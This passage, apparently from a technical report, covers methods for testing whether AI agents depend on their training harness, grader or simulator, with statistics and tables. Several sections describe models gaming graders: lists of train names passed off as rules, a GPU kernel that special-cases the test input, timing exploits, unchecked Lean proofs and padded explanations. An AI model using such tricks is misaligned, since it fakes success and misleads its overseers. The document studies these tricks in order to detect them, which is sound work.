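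In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) improved a harness by changing only how it shortens old tool results and how it responds when the agent stalls. When there was little room for the history, the number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, and three other models improved too. A harness can also help a model it wasn't designed for. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness tuned automatically with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%.

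How much of a training gain seems to carry over to a new harness can depend on whether the tester measures it in points or proportions. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports that training in a harness called ZeroClaw raised a model's score there from 32.5 to 46.0. In two harnesses new to the model, the scores rose from 11.4 to 14.7 and from 12.2 to 16.8. The gain was 13.5 points in ZeroClaw but only 3.3 and 4.6 points in the new harnesses. As proportions, the gains were 42%, 29% and 38%, so the training may have carried over fairly well to harnesses that are harder in general. Evidence that a model depends on its training harness is stronger when both measures show it.

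The tester also has to run each combination more than once. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks, Liu and Han found that switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, and so did rerunning the same harness. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) ran a Qwen model on 413 issues in two harnesses. The model solved almost the same number in both, but in each it solved dozens that it missed in the other. Reruns of a single harness might well have differed by dozens too.

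Liu and Han would detect a 13-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time with 45 tasks, and a 5-point difference 80% of the time with 445 tasks. An extra loss combines two such differences, so detecting an extra loss takes roughly twice as many tasks as detecting a single difference of the same size.

### Large harness effects without dependence

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often affects the score more than the choice between leading models. They cite an automated process for improving harnesses that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, from 69.7% to 77.0% with the model unchanged. They also cite Epoch AI's finding that the choice of harness alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up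 to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

A better harness would also produce these figures, so they do not show artifact dependence. The Terminal-Bench harness is probably better, since Zhang and colleagues note that improvements made by this process carry over to other model families. Each SWE-bench range describes a single model. To attribute a range to dependence, a tester would need to know which harness the model trained in and how a reference model's score changed after the same switch.

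The researchers also ran three models in three harnesses of their own on 100 SWE-bench tasks, twice for each combination. The minimal harness never retries a failed call. The improved one adds retries and compresses the history, and the full one also checks the agent's work and can return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
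| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Every model gained at every step, as you would expect if each harness was better than the last. The variance in scores between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. But the researchers had picked models with similar scores and harnesses of deliberately different quality, so another selection could give a very different ratio. They also count six cases in which two models swapped ranks after a change of harness, but three of those depend on a gap of half a point, or one attempt out of 200.

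Liu and Han found much smaller differences between finished products. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues ask developers to publish a "Harness Card" with every score, listing details such as the step limit, tools, retry rules and how the history is handled. They accept comparisons that run all the models in one disclosed harness, or that run a grid of at least two models and two harnesses. Only the grid can reveal whether the results depend on the harness, and a single shared harness may favour whichever model was trained in it.

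### Results that vary by model family

A grid can show that a harness suits some models better than others without showing why. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One harness had the model alternate between thinking and acting in a simple loop. Another split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a complete plan before acting.

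On the harder questions, the planner-actor-rater harness beat the simple loop by 19 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7. The advantage was 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 for GPT-5.5, and both differences could be due to chance. Opus, the strongest of the Claude models, gained the most, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness. These figures exclude attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. If those count as wrong answers, the gain falls to 11 points for Haiku and 14 for Opus.

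The tools may explain much of the pattern. The simple loop gave the model a web browser. The other two harnesses gave it a text editor and a search tool, which used the model provider's own search where possible. These two harnesses improved Opus by similar amounts overall, as one would expect if the tools mattered more than the planning.

Comparing the two planning harnesses is safer because they had identical tools. Haiku answered 22.6% of the easier questions when it had to plan everything first, clearly fewer than with the planner, actor and rater harness. Gemini answered 84.3% with the same plan-first harness, and its scores in all three harnesses were within 6 points of each other. The order of work therefore affects some models far more than others, but nothing in the experiment links this to training. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites a similar result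 in which Claude models did best with one harness and OpenAI models with another.

### Coding models trained in one harness

The cause is easier to identify when the training harness is public and the model from before training is available. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested two open models that had learned from records of successful work in the OpenHands harness, along with the models from which they started. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved:

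| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before fine-tuning | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, fine-tuned from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, fine-tuned from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, while the model it was fine-tuned from scored 11 points lower, a difference of 18 points. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the score in OpenHands but raised it by less than half in mini-SWE-agent and by less than a third in OpenCode. The differences in points and in proportions both indicate that some of the improvement depended on OpenHands. However, both models' OpenHands scores came from other teams' runs, which weakens the comparison.

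SWE-Lego collapsed in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser could not read, so most of its attempts contained no usable action. A small translation program might fix this dependence on format, and the collapse does not mean that the model had lost the ability to repair code. In mini-SWE-agent, SWE-Lego lost fewer points than its starting model did.

Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models in a new harness mainly lack the planning habits of the training harness. When they told the Nebius model to write a plan first, its score in OpenCode rose by only 2.2 of the 14 points it had lost there. Either other habits matter more, or one planning step cannot replace the planning habits from training.

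Bai and colleagues compared an agent trained in a single harness with one trained in many combinations of harness parts. The first scored 59.8 in its training harness, 48.1 in 18 unfamiliar combinations of the parts and 46.0 in Claude Code. The second scored 59.6, 58.6 and 49.6 respectively. The second agent lost only 1 point in the unfamiliar combinations, so single-harness training explains most of the first agent's loss of about 12 points there. In Claude Code, the second agent lost 10 points, only about 4 fewer than the first.

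### Training under a minimal harness

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, controlled more of the details in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They varied three things separately:

- The harness had three levels. The minimal one gave each tool a one-line description, the middle one also listed the tools that would work at that moment, and the richest added detailed instructions and said what the agent was carrying.
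- The tool schema, meaning the tools' names and argument formats, also had three versions. To go to a drawer, the agent originally called `Go`. The renamed version used `NavigateTo`, and the merged version folded 13 tools into five, so the agent had to call `ReceptacleControl` with the action `navigate_to`.
- The tasks were easy, medium or hard, depending on the number of steps they needed.

They tested models in four situations: without extra training, after training under the same conditions, after training with a different tool schema, and after training on tasks of a different difficulty. They trained with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO, which scores whole attempts, and GiGPO, which also scores individual steps. These are success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, which always trained with the original tools:

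| Training | Harness in training and testing | Original tools | Renamed tools | Merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Minimal | 7.4% | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| GRPO | Minimal | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% |
| GiGPO | Minimal | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% |
| None | Richest | 29.0% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| GRPO | Richest | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% |
| GiGPO | Richest | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% |

The model trained with GRPO under the minimal harness scored 55.6% with the original tools and 2.7% with the merged tools. The untrained model did better with the merged tools than with the original ones, so the merged tools had not made the tasks harder. Relative to the untrained model's change in score, the trained model lost 59 points, and it scored lower than the untrained model with the merged tools.

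Renaming alone did little damage to this model, but a smaller 3-billion-parameter model trained the same way fell from 56.0% to 19.7%.

In the transcripts, the GiGPO agent under the minimal harness called tools that did not exist in any version, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, and 81% of its calls with the merged tools were invalid. Under the richest harness, only about 4% were invalid, though over a third of the valid ones could not be carried out at the time. The agents trained under that harness still had extra losses of 24 and 32 points, so they also depended on the original tools, but less. Some of their advantage may come from the hints they received during the test. The simulator supplies the list of usable tools, and a real product might not have one.

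The researchers also kept the original tools and changed the harness after training. The richest harness raised the untrained model's score from 7.4% to 29.0%, but the score of the model trained with GRPO under the minimal harness hardly changed, going from 55.6% to 55.4%. When GRPO training used the richest harness throughout, the model reached 77.9%. A tester who looked only at the trained model's transfer gap would find almost none and miss that the model no longer benefited from information that helped the untrained one. Kim and colleagues moved agents only from the minimal harness to richer ones, so they did not test how much an agent trained with the hints depends on them.

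In the last of the four situations, a GiGPO agent that trained only on hard tasks succeeded on 28.8% of all tasks under the minimal harness and 73.4% under the richest. This situation tests how well skills carry over to other tasks, so a low score is closer to overfitting than to artifact dependence. The drop after a change of tools also appeared in WebShop, a simulated shop, where an agent trained with GiGPO and few hints fell from 54.7% to 33.5%.

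### Newer models that invented fields

Outsiders rarely know which harness a commercial model was trained in. In *Better Models* (July 2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher described a fault that appeared in Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 but not in older Claude models. It occurred in a harness called Pi, whose edit tool takes a list of changes, each with one field for the old text and one for the new. The newer models often filled in both fields correctly but added a nonexistent one, such as `requireUnique` or `oldText2`. Pi rejected the call and prompted the model to try again.

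Ronacher could not reproduce the fault with a short, fresh request. When he continued one user's long session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's edit calls failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. Strict mode, a setting that appears to stop the model from writing fields outside the schema, eliminated the failures in his tests.

He suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something similar. Claude Code's edit tool takes the file's path, the old text, the new text and one optional setting, with no list. Claude Code also discards unknown fields and repairs many other mistakes without telling the model. If a call with an invented field still succeeds during training, it earns the same reward as a correct call, so training does not discourage inventing fields. The habit would then go unnoticed until someone ran the model in a stricter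 harness.

The explanation is plausible, but Ronacher could not inspect the training, and his failure rate comes from a single user's session. He gives no count of invented fields in Claude Code, where a tester could log each call before the software cleans it up. Running older and newer models with both edit formats, in the same long sessions, would show whether switching formats hurts the newer models more. The list format may also be hard because the model has to write long passages of code inside nested text and then close the brackets correctly, though that alone would not explain why the older models managed it.

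A rejected call is also less serious than a failed task, because the agent can try again. Liu and Han found little sign that a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, needs Claude Code. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in three Claude Code runs, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. When they removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved its usual number of tasks, give or take one.

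Developers' documents sometimes help to identify the training harness. OpenAI, for example, has documented the message format it used to train its open gpt-oss models. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) names mini-SWE-agent as one of that model's training harnesses, and warns that a model trained in only one harness may learn that harness's interface conventions instead of the task. Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists which version of the text-editor tool developers should use with Claude 4 models and which with earlier ones, but does not state which tools the models were trained with. According to Ronacher, the edit tool in Anthropic's own Claude Code does not follow the documented format. When no document names the training harness, a tester can include the developer's own product in the grid of harnesses and treat it as the likely H0.

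## Rechecking answers with a different grader

A grader usually scores the output only after the agent has finished, so the tester can change the grader without running the agent again. The tester can save an answer that passed and check whether the same answer also passes an independent or stricter grader. A new harness or new tool names would require another run, because they change the agent's input.

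### Grading the same answer twice

When two graders score the same output and give different verdicts, only the graders can account for the difference. Running the agent again for the second grader would add another possible cause, because language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can write a correct program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses the term fixed-corpus rescoring for scoring the same outputs with different graders. To compare successive repairs to a grader for GPU programs, the researchers collected one set of submitted programs and scored it with every version of the grader.

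The tester should save everything a grader might inspect, including files and the final state of any database, and rerun the original grader on the saved copy before trying a second one. If the verdict changes, something other than the answer affects it, such as random test inputs or the speed of the computer. It also helps to try the second grader on a few answers known to be right and a few known to be wrong.

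Suppose an agent wrote 200 programs, and two graders gave these verdicts:

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First grader accepts | 130 | 30 |
| First grader rejects | 10 | 30 |

The agent scores 80% with the first grader and 70% with the second, a difference of 20 programs out of 200. The graders disagree on 40 programs, because the first alone accepted 30 and the second alone accepted 10. The tester should read the 30 that only the first grader accepted. If 18 of them are wrong and 12 are correct, the first grader wrongly accepted 9% of all the programs, and the second wrongly rejected the 12 correct ones.

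The tester should also regrade answers from a reference policy, here the same model before it trained against the first grader. In the example, the second grader rejects 19% of the trained model's passing answers. If it rejects only 3% of the earlier model's passing answers, training has probably taught the model to use the first grader's flaws, whereas a rate of 18% would suggest that it probably hasn't.

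Regrading can still miss a problem. If the agent saw the first grader's verdicts while it worked, its answer may already fit that grader, and only a new run can show what it would have done with different feedback. Two graders that both follow the contract faithfully will also share any flaw in the reward it specifies.

### Isomorphic Perturbation Testing

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) built a second grader that differs from the first only in the names of the objects. They used puzzles in which the model has to write a logical rule that explains which trains go east. In a small example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west.

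The usual grader applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that every train gets the right direction. It doesn't compare the rule with a stored answer because a correct rule can take many forms. A model can pass this check without finding a rule, by listing the trains and their directions.

*Isomorphic Perturbation Testing* catches such lists. After the model has answered, the second grader renames every train and car in the puzzle, but keeps properties such as colour. It then applies the original answer to the renamed puzzle:

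| Answer | Trains named train0 and train1 | Trains named t1 and t2 |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| train0 goes east and train1 goes west | Passes | Fails, because there is no train0 |

Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the old names but fails with the new ones. The model never sees the new names, so they cannot make its task harder, as renaming its tools could.

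Some shortcuts were plain lists, but others looked more like rules. In one puzzle, for example, GPT-5 answered that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of the other cars it named, up to car10_1. A person skimming the answers might well accept this one.

The researchers gave each model 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, took more shortcuts when it had more time to reason:

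| Reasoning effort | Real rules, levels 11–15 | Real rules, levels 16–20 | Shortcuts, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 26% | 8% | 0 |
| Medium | 50% | 23% | 32 |
| High | 74% | 44% | 84 |

Helff and colleagues suggest that models may spend the extra effort on finding shortcuts instead of reasoning better. But on the 500 hardest puzzles, GPT-5-mini found about 210 more real rules and just over 80 more shortcuts at high effort than at low effort.

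All the models combined took 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, produced nearly three-quarters of the total. The other models together show the same pattern, with about 4 shortcuts in the easier half and 130 in the harder half.

### Did the grader teach the shortcut?

GPT-4o and other models trained without reinforcement learning against automatic graders took no shortcuts. However, the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two open Olmo 3 models that did have this training also took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, a later version with more of the same training, took 13.

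A pair of training runs gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy with the ordinary grader and the other with the renaming grader, and kept everything else the same. Throughout training, they scored both copies with both graders, out of a maximum of 10.

In the copy trained with the ordinary grader, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the other copy, the gap stayed close to zero. The ordinary grader therefore caused the shortcuts in this experiment, but with only one pair of runs, it is unclear how much the result would vary.

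The models might have misunderstood what form of answer to give, though the results make this less likely. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini wrote real rules for almost all of the easy puzzles and resorted to lists of train names mainly when the rules were hard to find. The paper's example calls for a "minimal logic rule" that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes. A list of names does not fit that description, but the wording doesn't explicitly forbid naming individual trains. A tester could settle the question by adding a sentence that bans names and counting the shortcuts again. If the shortcuts disappeared, the models had been treating a list as an acceptable last resort.

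All of this evidence comes from one kind of logic puzzle. The method works on other tasks only if the tester can change something that a correct answer should ignore, and many tasks have no obvious feature like that.

### GPU kernels that skipped the work

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The benchmark KernelBench tests whether language models can rewrite operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, as faster kernels. Its grader compares the output of each kernel with that of the original PyTorch operation and measures how long each takes to run.

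One of the operations, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others alone. KernelBench drew its test inputs from between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always identical to the input. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the test's dimensions. The kernel passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times.

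The researchers regraded existing kernels on four versions of each input: the original, one three times as large, one a hundredth as large, and one with the signs reversed. The ReLU kernel fails on the reversed input. It would have passed a test with different dimensions, because it computes ReLU properly whenever it does not detect the original test.

With the new grader, the average speed of GPT-5.5's correct kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. Most of that drop came from a fairer comparison rather than from catching tricks, because the researchers had also switched on a faster PyTorch mode that users can enable with one line of code. On tasks that chain several operations, this change alone lowered the figure from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the extra inputs lowered it only to 0.85. On single operations such as ReLU, where tricks are easier, the extra inputs lowered it from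 1.37 to 1.17. Testers should therefore change one part of a grader at a time, as with a harness.

GPT-5.5's trick also may not come from training against KernelBench. Two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both flagged six of them, and four of those were real shortcuts. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompt and generated new kernels, none of those shortcuts worked. This suggests that the models that wrote the kernels were using information in the prompt.

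*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model that exploited a flaw in KernelBench's timing while being trained with reinforcement learning to make kernels faster. The model learned to create additional streams, which are separate queues of work on the processor. These distorted the timing and produced a measured speedup of 18 times, although the computation was no faster.

Another fault let incorrect kernels pass. According to *Kevin* (2025), the KernelBench software ran PyTorch first, and the tested kernel could then reuse the memory that still held PyTorch's answer. A kernel that computed only part of the result would still pass. The researchers fixed this by running the tested kernel first. Such tricks remain common enough to matter. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark with extra checks, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The largest group of these used lower numerical precision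 than the task required.

### Proofs that Lean never checked

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A small program at its centre, called the kernel, checks every step of a proof, so people don't have to trust the proof's author. But the kernel can only check what the surrounding software passes to it.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a flaw in that surrounding software. The command `apply?`, which searches Lean's library for a useful next step, could leave a gap in a proof without reporting an error. If the proof also contained a particular kind of type error, Lean stopped before sending the theorem to the kernel and showed no warning. At least three proofs from the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed this way, one on the benchmark miniF2F and two on PutnamBench.

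Lean 4.20.0 fixed the flaw, so a tester can expose such a proof by checking the same file in a later version. A tester could also check whether the theorem exists in Lean after the file has run, because in these cases Lean had silently dropped it. Switching to a different checker might not help. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that comparator, a strict tool that limits the axioms and commands a proof may use, would not address this flaw.

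They conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for this, since a model that often uses a common search command could trigger the flaw by accident. Counting the proofs that rely on the flaw before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training made them more frequent.

The kernel itself has also had soundness bugs, which *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines as bugs that let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean 4.32.1 fixed one that was found with the help of an OpenAI model. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more that OpenAI had reported, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to produce two separate proofs of a contradiction.

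More often, the problem is what the proof assumes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit of 44 machine-written proofs that Lean had compiled. The audit rejected 19 because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, so checking for the placeholder takes little effort.

A second checker can reveal a fault in the first only if it does not have the same fault. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) measured this by planting errors in proofs about simple games, then checking them with a Python program and with a Lean-based procedure. Both caught all 12 invalid proofs. Only the Lean procedure caught the three cases in which the Python and Lean versions of a game disagreed. Neither caught any of the 18 errors in the rules of the games, because both took the rules as given.

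### Fuzzing a grader before training

Developers can fuzz the grader with altered answers to look for these flaws before a model can learn them. They start with tasks whose answers are known, generate many kinds of wrong answers, and collect the ones that pass. Each kind that passes points to a missing check, which they add before trying again with new alterations.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tried this on three graders with deliberate defects. The mathematics grader accepted an answer if the first number in it was right, even if the final answer was wrong. The tool-call grader checked that the required fields were present but not what they contained. The code grader ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that merely printed the expected text. Over ten rounds, the graders accepted an average of 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls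 and 56% of wrong programs.

Ray then added checks one by one. These are the wrong answers that still passed after each repair in one such sequence:

| Grader | Wrong answers tested | Accepted at first | Accepted after each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 100 | 28 (require a marked final answer), 28 (reject contradictions), 0 (compare numbers exactly) |
| Tool calls | 500 | 437 | 374 (check the tool's name), 187 (check the values), 124 (reject extra fields), 62 (reject duplicates), 0 (allow no surrounding text) |
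| Code | 100 | 55 | 26 (ignore printed text), 0 (add hidden tests) |

Zero here means only that the repaired graders rejected every error Ray thought to generate. The high starting rates also provide little evidence about ordinary graders, because Ray added the defects deliberately.

To see how existing software would do, Ray also ran some of the cases through math-verify, an open-source answer checker. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the correct number in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. Accepting them was a mistake only if the contract requires the final answer to be marked.

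A result of zero can also mislead. The checker jsonschema accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them. Developers should therefore count unreadable answers separately from those the grader read and rejected.

Ray also tested how quickly a simple search guided only by the reward would find a flaw. Using a fixed pool of answer templates, the search found one within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls. A real model has to come up with the wrong answer by itself, so a flaw that fuzzing reveals may never affect training. Two experiments from 2026 measured when such flaws do affect it.

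### Padding learned from a generous grader

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) created a task for which they could calculate the true score of every answer. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model sees a decision and must explain it by naming the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The true score rewards naming all the relevant features and penalises naming irrelevant ones.

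The researchers then weakened this exact grader in seven ways. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each kind of weakened grader, while the exact grader scored every answer in the background. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on new cases. These are some of its scores after training, with two values where the researchers ran the training twice:

| Grader used in training | True score afterwards |
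|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Rewards naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Rewards naming relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Uses another language model to identify the named features | 0.865 |

In the first run that rewarded naming enough features, that grader gave the final model 0.940 on cases where its true score was 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. A typical answer late in training named eight features when only three mattered, because a long list almost always contains enough of the right ones. Within the first third of training, the model was already naming more features than in any other run.

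The grader that checked only the decision caused a different problem. The model nearly always got the decision right, so its attempts earned equal rewards and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Before training, the researchers had given each grader pairs of prepared explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The grader that encouraged padding preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time, and the one that ignored reasons did no better than chance. The researchers found that this error rate, together with whether a grader scored too high or too low on average, predicted the kind of failure well.

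In the original experiment, training for sufficient features left the model 0.218 below the one that trained with the exact grader. The gap was smaller in all ten replications with other software and models, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, and in three it was small enough to be due to chance. For one model, the gap grew from 0.017 to 0.087 after the researchers gave it more preparatory training, so a model may need some skill at the task before it can exploit the grader.

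### Leaky tests that changed the score but not the model

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a flaw that inflated rewards without measurably changing what the model learned. Zhang set the design and main analysis in advance. The tasks were 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a collection with about three tests per problem. These tests are *leaky*, meaning they let some wrong programs pass. A related project provides about 105 extra tests per problem.

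Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original tests as the reward, and again with only the extra tests, using five runs of 400 steps for each. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. But on 292 new problems graded with extra tests, the two sets of models differed by only 0.20 points. The 90% confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.74, was well within the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance for a harmless difference.

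The model did not learn to write more wrong programs that passed the original tests. These made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs early in training and 15.2% late, a difference that could be chance. Untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and could use them to predict fairly well which problems would have wrong programs rewarded during training (rank correlation 0.80). Zhang also found no increase in 800-step runs with two other model families, although the experiment could easily have missed a small rise in one of them.

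The reward scheme helps explain this. Training compares attempts at the same problem in groups of eight. If a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. All the credit goes to wrong programs only when every passing attempt is wrong, which happened in 12% of the Qwen model's groups with at least one pass.

The wrong programs also had little in common. In the largest recurring case, all 55 were different. Padding, by contrast, is a single habit that raises the score on nearly every question. Listing trains is also a single habit, and on hard puzzles it is much easier than finding a rule.

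Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies and similarly conclude that the damage from a grader's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and repeat what triggers them. In one experiment they describe, a grader rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time.

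Zhang's result covers short problems and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which may be too weak to discover a general trick. But it shows that a large gap between two graders can exist before any training against the first one. A tester who checks only the trained model's answers therefore cannot tell whether training caused the gap.

### When the second grader is wrong

The second grader can also reject valid answers. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed only 47.57% of them as wrong. Many of the others failed because an extra test was faulty, used an input that the problem did not allow, required an arbitrary convention or ran out of time. The figure was 68.84% in the first version of the audit and fell as Zhang identified more of these causes.

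Graders that compare a final answer with a stored one, such as "1/2" with "0.5", are especially prone to false alarms. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. In another audit, four configurations of common mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the stored ones. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of them. Swapping one for the other could produce a large gap in scores even if the policy depended on neither.

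Repairing a grader that accepts wrong answers can make it reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote extra tests for software tasks, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Testers can catch this by first running the reference solution, and several other correct solutions in different styles, through the second grader.

Two graders can also both reject every answer because the task is impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 Lean problems that were unprovable as written. Two provers had solved none of the original problems. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two.

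## Deciding what a failed or passed test shows

Artifact dependence is only one of at least six possible explanations for a drop in score after a swap. A sound policy can also look bad because the second grader or simulator is faulty, or because a sound second simulator is connected incorrectly.

| Explanation | What went wrong | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The policy was lucky in M0 or unlucky in M1 | Repeat both measurements on fresh trials | The gap mostly disappears |
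| Wiring error | The connecting code passes on the wrong values | Send fixed commands to both, without the policy | The outcomes differ within a few steps |
| Faulty second implementation | M1 breaks the task contract | Run a simple scripted solution in M1 and compare what happens with the contract | M1 does something the contract forbids |
| Harder task | M1 obeys the contract but is harder for everyone | Run a reference policy in both | The reference loses about as much |
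| General fragility | The policy has no margin for error | Make small, unrelated changes inside M0 | Most of them hurt the policy too |
| Artifact dependence | The policy needs something that M1 lacks | Move the suspected artifact between M0 and M1 | Success follows the artifact |

Testers should run quick checks before slower ones, because an input error can look like complete dependence on the simulator. For example, a robot that receives its joint readings in the wrong order falls over at once. Isaac Lab's *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer*, a guide to moving walking policies between the PhysX and Newton engines, supplies a script that puts the joints in the right order. The script assumes that readings about the robot's body come before the joint readings. If a policy uses another layout, the tester needs to change the code, or the test will measure the effect of misordered inputs instead of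 the policy's dependence on the simulator.

A faulty M1 can reject a policy that works. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of research on robot hands, cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm. Runs without a learned policy give the clearest evidence of a fault. In one such case, from the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues audited, PhysX threw cans out of baskets.

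A test can easily make the task harder by accident. Abuelsamen describes a set of two-handed grasps that held in 54% of attempts in Isaac Gym. When another team ran the same grasps in MuJoCo, they held half as often, but that team also used a lower friction coefficient, which makes objects harder for any hand to hold. Without a reference, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from changing the physics engine.

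General fragility is the explanation most similar to artifact dependence. Suppose a walking policy loses 30 points in M1. It also loses about 30 in M0 when a tester delays its commands by 5 milliseconds or adds a little sensor noise. All of these changes are within the contract. The policy is bad at coping with change in general, so looking for one responsible quirk would waste time.

### The excess gap

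Subtracting the reference policy's loss gives the *excess gap*:

excess gap = policy's transfer gap − reference policy's transfer gap.

This is the "extra loss" from the harness comparison, applied to any kind of swap. The best reference is again usually the same model before it trained in M0, as in Gu and colleagues' tool-renaming tests.

Here is an invented case with 100 trials in each cell:

| | Successes in M0 | Successes in M1 | Transfer gap |
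|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 80 | 50 | 30 points |
| Reference | 60 | 55 | 5 points |

The excess gap is 25 points, and its standard error measures how much it could vary by chance. For the four success rates p, the values of p(1 − p) are 0.16, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.2475, which add up to 0.8975. The standard error is the square root of this sum divided by the 100 trials, which is 0.095, or 9.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 6 to 44 points.

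The policy probably lost more than the reference, but the tester cannot tell whether the difference is trivial or enormous. With 400 trials per cell and the same success rates, the standard error would halve and the interval would narrow to about 16 to 34. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the reference's two cells, so running the policy hundreds of times helps little if the reference is run only twenty times.

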